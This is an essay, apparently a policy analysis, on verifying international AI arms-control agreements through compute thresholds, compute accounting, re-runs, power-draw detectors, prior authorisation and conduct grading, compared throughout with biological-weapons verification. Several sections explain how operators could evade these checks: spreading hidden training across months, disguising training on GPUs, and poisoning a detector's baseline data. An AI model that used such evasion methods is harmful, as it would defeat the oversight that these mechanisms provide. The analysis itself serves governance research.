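Inspectors do best when a measurement can separate what is banned from what is allowed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable test. Researchers are trying to interpret the calculations inside models, but their methods do not yet give conclusive results that experts would generally accept.

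Biology had no such test for purpose either, so the comparison with missiles does not by itself make AI the harder case. AI differs from biology in what follows the dual-use stage. Developing a germ weapon takes more than growing a culture. Soviet scientists had to test weapons in the open air, on an island in the Aral Sea, and a leak could kill people downwind, as one did in Sverdlovsk. A team planning a cyberattack can rehearse it on a private copy of the target's network, where a failed test kills nobody and leaves no evidence outside the building.

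A general-purpose model may not have a distinct later stage, because the same copy can do both permitted and prohibited work. AI also changes quickly. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, note that the technology may advance while diplomats are still negotiating, so a sign that was informative at the start of talks might be useless by the end.

Some features of AI help inspectors. Computers can record every step of a model's training and every user request, whereas a flask of bacteria contains no record of its owner's intent. Testers can put thousands of questions to a copy of a model without using it up. The largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which makes them harder to hide than a weapons team inside a vaccine factory. AI companies also employ many people who change jobs and talk to journalists, while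 Soviet scientists could not leave the country freely.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper on failures of cooperation, lists "verification impossibility" and low barriers to entry among the reasons why AI is harder to control than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. These claims are too strong for the largest training runs, which few organisations can afford and which are hard to conceal. They are closer to the truth for small models, which a few people can adapt on ordinary equipment.

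But inspectors can use most of the helpful features only to judge a project's size or a model's abilities. They can learn much about its purpose only from records and staff, and a government can keep both secret. If researchers eventually learn to read a model's goals from its parameters, that would be an advance over what inspectors can do in biology, but the model's goals may differ from its owner's. The purpose of AI work therefore looks harder to judge than that of work with germs or chemicals, and much harder when the model is general-purpose.

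### How doubt changes behaviour

A government that can't rule out cheating may hedge by preparing for it. Suppose an attack with a secret weapon would cost it 30 times as much as a defence programme that would prevent the damage. At a 2 per cent chance of attack, its expected loss is 0.6 times the programme's cost, so it doesn't build the programme. At 5 per cent, the expected loss is 1.5 times the cost, so it does.

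That programme will probably include dangerous germs and a test chamber. If the neighbouring government reasons as in the example above, its suspicion rises from 5 to 17 per cent, and its expected loss rises to more than five times the cost of a defence programme. It then has good reason to build a large defence programme of its own, which gives the first government more reason to worry, even though neither has broken the treaty.

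President Nixon announced the end of the American germ weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Yet Soviet officials went beyond defence and apparently increased their production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed that the United States was doing the same, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012), which reports on the history by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas. The United States had encouraged that belief through a covert campaign in the late 1960s, which falsely implied that it had a clandestine programme, according to the summary of the book in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake".

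They claim only that the mistaken belief may have driven the expansion. Zilinskas gives other causes, including the ambitions of Soviet biologists, who offered the army genetically engineered weapons partly to establish the new science in a country that had fallen behind. Inspections would have weakened only one of these motives. Still, after visiting American sites in December 1991, Alibek concluded that the Americans had no weapons programme. A similar visit fifteen years earlier might have persuaded other officials, or at least made their fears harder to defend.

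Doubt also produces accusations that are hard to settle. Sverdlovsk remained in dispute for more than a decade, and Russia's complaints of 2022 are still open. At the 2001 review conference, American officials accused several states of cheating. Iran and Libya objected, and Iran wanted complaints to come with "factual and concrete evidences". Rissanen says the American accusations inadvertently strengthened the case for verification, because inspectors could have investigated them.

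When intent cannot be observed, doubts about compliance can harm even states that are cooperating. In April 2002 the US administration decided not to certify that Russia was complying with its BWC obligations. The doubt may have been reasonable, but the decision hampered an American programme that would have made both countries safer by reducing the danger from Russia's weapons complex, including the legacy of the Soviet programme.

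The honest side is also at a broader disadvantage under a purpose-based ban. It gives up the weapon, spends money on defence against those that have not, and may open its laboratories without being able to clear its name, while a cheat only has to maintain its cover. Under an AI agreement, a company that truthfully described a borderline project and stopped it would lose ground to a competitor that continued similar work under a more innocent description.

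Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes keep a bargain without an outside authority, because each can punish the other for cheating. Dasdan notes that the classic proof of this assumes each side can see what the other does. Later work in economics relaxes this assumption but still requires informative signals about the other side's conduct. If prohibited and permitted work look alike, a state that retaliates on suspicion will often punish an innocent rival, but never retaliating would not deter cheating.

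### Is an unverifiable ban still worth having?

Defenders of the BWC reply that a ban can work without inspectors. It establishes that decent governments do not make germ weapons, it ends open programmes, and it turns an insider's report into evidence of a crime. The treaty's history partly supports each claim.

CBW Events credits the BWC with a major part in "an underlying success", because germ weapons did not spread as widely over the past half-century as many commentators had feared. This is plausible but hard to prove, since armies had other reasons to avoid weapons that act slowly and can infect their own side. The two best-known renunciations also came before the treaty. Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that Britain had already given up its programme when it proposed the ban, and that the United States announced the end of its own in 1969.

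The treaty probably did more to stop governments from starting or restarting programmes in the open. No government today claims a right to have germ weapons, and even those that other states accuse of having them insist that their work is peaceful. But the Soviet Union was hiding its programme decades before any treaty prohibited one, so the BWC cannot be the only reason for later governments' silence. In 1938 the Soviet defence minister, Kliment Voroshilov, said publicly that the country was fully prepared to use gas and germs if its enemies did so first. According to Zilinskas, Kremlin leaders considered the remark a gross indiscretion.

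Forcing a weapons programme into secrecy has benefits as well as dangers. A secret arsenal cannot deter anyone, an army cannot train openly with it, and the scientists cannot publish their results. However, the ban on germ weapons did not keep the Soviet programme small, and may even have made it more attractive, since Soviet leaders could expect most of their rivals to have no such weapons.

The argument about insiders is the strongest. Without the BWC, Pasechnik would have been describing a lawful arsenal, and Britain and the United States would have had far less ground for demanding visits. An insider's report can also be much better evidence than an inspection. Suppose that defectors give detailed reports on 30 per cent of prohibited programmes and false ones on 0.3 per cent of permitted programmes. A single report would then raise the probability that a programme is prohibited from 5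 per cent to about 84 per cent.

Relying on insiders to reveal intent works only if false reports are rare. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials relied on an Iraqi defector who described mobile laboratories for making germ weapons and later admitted that he had lied. Insiders can also come forward too late. Pasechnik defected seventeen years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty, and Yeltsin admitted to the programme only after the Soviet state had collapsed.

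The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2002) warned that any hostile use of germs or chemicals, especially by a major state, could erode the norm altogether. The revelation of the secret Soviet programme evidently did not do so. More states joined the BWC after 1992, and none cited the Soviet breach as a reason to resume its own work. Yeltsin helped by presenting the programme as a wrong that he was ending.

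An AI norm would have less to build on than the norm against biological weapons. People have long felt a special revulsion at spreading disease, and a biologist asked to make a plague weapon would know at once that something was wrong. A ban on designing AI to kill large numbers of people could draw on the same feeling. But a programmer asked to find flaws in hospital software may well be helping to protect the hospital, and might have nothing to report until somebody used those flaws in an attack.

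## What could an AI agreement add to a purpose test?

An inspector who cannot tell what a programmer's work is for can still find out how much compute it uses, whether the project's records are true, whether anyone approved it and how carefully its staff work. An AI agreement could add rules on each of these to a purpose-based ban. Some of these rules would make it harder to lie about a project's purpose, though none would reveal it directly. Others would apply to dangerous work whatever its purpose.

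### A limit on the size of training runs

Under the types and quantities test, a stock can be too large for the purpose its owner claims. The nearest equivalent in AI to the size of a stock is training compute. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has two main thresholds:

- Developers may train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
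- Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft bans training unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception.

For models that already exist when the agreement starts, the draft bans further training above 10^23 FLOP. Developers have published many of these models, so nobody can stop people from using them, but governments could still stop large modifications.

The draft supports these thresholds with a limit on hardware. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a declared facility. An H100 has a rated peak of 989 trillion operations a second, so sixteen can do about 1.58 × 10^16. Dividing each threshold by that speed gives the shortest time in which they could reach it:

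- 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) is about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
- 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, or 731 days.

Sixteen undeclared chips could pass the monitoring threshold in about a week but would have to run continuously for two years to reach the ban threshold. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could reach the ban threshold in 28 hours, so occasional visits would be useless.

Inspectors can check a limit like this without asking about motives. Scher and colleagues compare it to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The limit is more like the CWC's one-tonne ceiling on Schedule 1 chemicals than its types and quantities test, because the same number applies to every purpose.

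A closer counterpart would compare the compute requested with the compute the task needs. If a hospital group asked to use 5 × 10^23 FLOP on a model that reads X-rays, and similar models had needed a thousandth of that, the mismatch would be a good reason to ask questions. The comparison fails for a general-purpose model, because its developer can truthfully say that more compute would make it better at almost everything.

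Scale also doesn't reveal a project's purpose. If one laboratory uses 5 × 10^22 FLOP on a model that designs vaccines and another uses the same amount on a model that designs toxins, their chips, electricity bills and FLOP counts could all be identical.

The limits would also become outdated. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years, and the sixteen chips could train it in nine days. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that an expert panel revise the limits whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. They call compute an indirect proxy for risk, but prefer it to tests for dangerous abilities as the main trigger because tests can miss dangers nobody has thought of.

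Lower limits are harder to enforce because inspectors have to find smaller groups of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that the search for hidden chips would fail before the other controls did. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Some owners of the rest are also known, but hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

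### Checking declared work against records

If a company says it used its chips in March to train a vaccine model, inspectors can check that claim against its logs, electricity use and network traffic. They can also rerun part of the work to see whether they get the same result. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for both, and requires chips to be switched off if inspectors still cannot get enough assurance. An operator could therefore lose the use of its chips without a proven violation, and a hospital that relied on them would lose its service too.

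*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify it, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to fit a prohibited run. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. At peak speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 281,000 of them, or 39 per cent, which would be difficult to hide in one month. An operator who spread the run over a year would have to hide only about 3 per cent of each month's chip-hours. A run of 10^22 FLOP needs about 2,800 chip-hours, so to rule one out, inspectors would have to account for 99.6 per cent of the month's total.

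Inspectors can test the register by re-running a random sample of jobs. Suppose that all jobs are the same size and 5 per cent of the entries are false. A sample of 60 then has just under a 5 per cent chance of including no false entry (0.95^60). If only 0.4 per cent of the entries are false, inspectors need a sample of about 750 for the same chance of catching one.

This assumes that a re-run gives a clear answer, which is hard to achieve. Large training systems rarely produce exactly the same numbers twice, because thousands of chips do not always finish their steps in the same order. *OVIG* (2026), which presents a method that tolerates small differences, notes that exact replay is difficult in systems built for speed and that cryptographic proofs of training still take a lot of resources at scale. The method in *SciCheck* (2026) does give a clear answer, but on networks with 300,000 parameters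 the full check took 1.7 to 2.3 times the resources needed to train the model again. Today's largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

Inspectors would also need a computer that both sides trust, because the operator will not want to hand its model to a rival and the rival will not trust the operator's machine. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" and expect most of the verification methods in their report to need years of research and development.

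Sensors outside the chip have had better results, though only in small experiments. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, which was answering requests and sitting idle. Software learned this pattern and flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In a longer test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds. An earlier method, which learned from examples of training, caught only 43 per cent of one disguise it had not seen before.

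The software also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate well, but at that rate a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The test used a small model, and Kimpson did not test the software against an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the detector.

A dishonest operator could also corrupt the recordings of permitted work that set the alarm level. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the software stopped detecting one of the disguises completely. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so an inspector would have had no warning. It also still detected ordinary training, so testing it with a sample of that would not have exposed the fault.

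These methods check whether an operator did the work it declared, but not whether that work was allowed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) notes that a power meter alone cannot even confirm that the declared work ran. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a data centre and later matching it to the declared jobs, but explicitly leaves aside whether those jobs comply with the rules.

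For a narrow model, an honest record can be good evidence of purpose. If the scientists who reversed a drug-discovery score to look for poisons had been required to keep records detailed enough to re-run their work, they could not have hidden the reversal by changing the score back, because the normal score would have produced different molecules from those in the log. An honest record of a chatbot's training gives no such evidence, because it is as consistent with a weapons programme as with a homework service.

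Inspectors could also compare the declared work with the organisation's ordinary business. A shipping company that rents thousands of chips to design proteins, for example, should be able to explain why. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this check as relatively established and not invasive, but low in effectiveness. A government that wanted a front for designing toxins would naturally choose a drug company, because protein design would fit its ordinary business.

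### Permission before training

Under Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues, anyone who wants to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must provide the code, access to the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing before training starts. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and stop the work if the model shows worrying abilities.

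Prior authorisation makes a breach easier to prove, because the draft presumes a prohibited aim when a run lacks the approval it needed. It also makes developers explain a project while it can still be changed. For example, an inspector who sees that a tomato-disease model will be trained on pictures of warships can refuse approval before there is a model to copy.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which four include approval before training and three include re-running declared work. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose chips that need a licence to run, but concede that some mechanisms that depend on modified hardware are not ready for use.

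A permit shows that inspectors accepted a plan, but the plan may be false. A permit also covers only one training run. Once a company has an approved protein model, it can fine-tune a copy on toxins with less than 10^22 FLOP, which would need no further approval under the draft.

Rivalry could also distort the decisions. Either inspector can refuse, and Article IV does not require a reason, so an American official could block a Chinese medical project to protect an American company, or the reverse. The version of the treaty on If Anyone Builds It, a website for a book about the dangers of superintelligence, is easier on developers. It treats 30 days without a reply as approval, though the agency can extend the deadline any number of times. Automatic approval protects honest developers from slow reviews, but it also lets a dangerous project start if nobody reads the application in time. This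 version also keeps information about declared runs inside the agency unless the agency finds a violation, whereas the later draft shares it with both governments.

Some people would break the rule by accident. The draft counts large-scale searches for the best training settings as training if they change a model's parameters. A university group that planned to use 8 × 10^21 FLOP and then repeated a failed experiment could pass 10^22 without noticing. A warning would make more sense than an accusation in such cases.

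### Grading conduct

The INTENT framework (Bijl et al., Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2025) grades biology laboratories on their conduct rather than their intent. Its four indicators could apply to AI roughly as follows.

| Indicator | Warning signs in a biology laboratory | Possible equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical risk | Dangerous germs without a good reason, or poor containment | Dangerous abilities that the task does not need, or weak protection against theft of the model |
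| Executive oversight | No safety committee, poor training or little supervision by senior scientists | Nobody with authority to stop a project |
| Negligence | Missing records, safety plans or staff checks | Missing training logs, test results or staff checks |
| Transparency | Refused audits, hidden methods or vague aims | Refused outside tests, or a vague account of what the model is for |

A laboratory's average score would put it in one of four tiers. Tier 1 laboratories follow international norms. Tier 2 laboratories are probably peaceful but inconsistent about safety. Tier 3 covers clear violations of safety and security norms, and hidden or unexplained work. Tier 4 is for laboratories where strong circumstantial evidence suggests deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence.

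A low grade can lead a laboratory to fix its safeguards even when nobody meant any harm. This is useful for AI, where a careless developer may be as dangerous as a hostile one. But Bijl and colleagues also assume that missing safeguards can imply intent, which is the weakest step in their argument. Laboratories also lack safeguards because they are poor, new or badly run. Secrecy is also weak evidence of intent, because most military laboratories, including purely defensive ones, would refuse some audits.

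Bijl and colleagues admit several weaknesses. Governments may see the audits as interference or espionage, and may disagree about what counts as "sufficient oversight", especially when poorer countries have different standards and fewer resources. The BWC has no trained auditors, data systems or procedures for the work. Combining safety with security can also make it harder to tell a mistake from a violation, and stretch a small budget over both.

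Another problem with grades for AI is that two honest auditors could put the same company in different tiers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no consensus on the best way to model AI risks. Engineers can list most of the ways a nuclear reactor might fail, but nobody can do that for a system with general abilities that people use in unpredictable settings.

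Averaging the grades makes them even less useful, because good paperwork can offset dangerous work. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could instead go wherever any single indicator reached 4.

### How the additions compare

| Addition | Coverage | Intrusiveness | False accusations | Resistance to technical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limits | Large training runs, whatever their purpose | Moderate: inspectors locate chips and measure their use | Few, mostly from miscounting | Poor, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling |
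| Checks on declared work | Work at declared sites | High: inspectors see logs and sometimes code and data | Some, when sensors or re-runs give misleading results | Moderate, because new chips and methods need new tests |
| Prior authorisation | Every run above the threshold | Very high: rival governments see plans in advance | Few mistakes about facts, but harmless work without a permit is a breach | Moderate, if officials keep updating the threshold and approved methods |
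| Graded conduct | Any organisation that admits auditors | High: auditors examine management and records | Many mild ones, especially of poor laboratories | Good for management standards, weaker for technical risk |

Compute limits and prior authorisation have the clearest rules, but both depend on a number that must be updated repeatedly. Graded conduct would last longest without revision because good record-keeping means much the same whatever the technology. However, it is the least suitable basis for punishment because the grades depend so much on the auditor.

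### Small specialised systems

Compute limits do not restrict small models built for a harmful task. The student's hacking model needed about 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in two and a half minutes. The draft's monitoring threshold is about 4,000 times that amount. The models that Ukraine's military uses would also be too small for the limits to cover.

Lowering the threshold would not solve this. A limit that covered the student's model would also cover much ordinary work on home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to do so.

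A purpose-based ban can cover what the limits miss because it applies to models of any size. A model trained on a laptop to help poison a city's water would be illegal from the start. This argument is legally sound, and the ban would have some practical value, because police who found the training data on a seized computer would have evidence of a crime.

The reply is much weaker when it comes to inspection. A small project needs no permit, uses little electricity and may run on chips that nobody has registered. The rest of the agreement would then not help enforce the purpose rule, and enforcement would depend on informers, luck and careless publication, as when researchers found the warship dataset on a public website. The combined agreement would prohibit small weapons models, but its drafters could not promise that inspectors would find them.

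### Combining the additions with a purpose ban

The table applies three designs to four projects. The middle design applies the purpose ban to everything and also bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. The last design adds prior authorisation for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, with logs and re-runs.

| Project | Purpose ban alone | With compute limits | With limits, authorisation and record checks |
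|---|---|---|---|
| A small model for attacking hospitals | Illegal, hard to prove | Illegal, hard to prove | Illegal, hard to prove |
| A secret run of 10^25 FLOP to build a better office assistant | Legal | Illegal, and its size is enough proof | Illegal, and its size is enough proof |
| A toxin model of 10^23 FLOP that its developer calls vaccine research | Illegal, hard to prove | Illegal, hard to prove | Illegal, and its code and data may prove it |
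| A published chatbot that a ministry uses to plan an attack | Illegal, hard to prove | Illegal, hard to prove | Illegal, hard to prove |

Compute limits make the largest difference when a developer's purpose is peaceful, because a purpose test does nothing in that case. Authorisation and record checks help most with medium-sized models built for a particular task. Neither does much when the ministry uses a finished general-purpose model, because that involves no training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder to check whether people are using an existing model for something dangerous than whether they are training a new one.

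The combination's exceptions, which cover medicine among other fields, are also a weak point. A government that wanted a very large model could call it medical, and officials would again have to judge its purpose, with more at stake than usual. They could reduce the danger by limiting the training data as well as the size, since a model trained only on scans and patient records is unlikely to become good at programming. They could also require tests of the model's general abilities before anyone uses it.

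Some parts could start much earlier than others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Governments could therefore begin by declaring large data centres, counting chips and admitting inspectors, then add re-running when the methods work on large systems. Grades for conduct would be most useful for deciding where to send inspectors first, because a mistaken grade would then lead to an unnecessary visit rather than a conviction.
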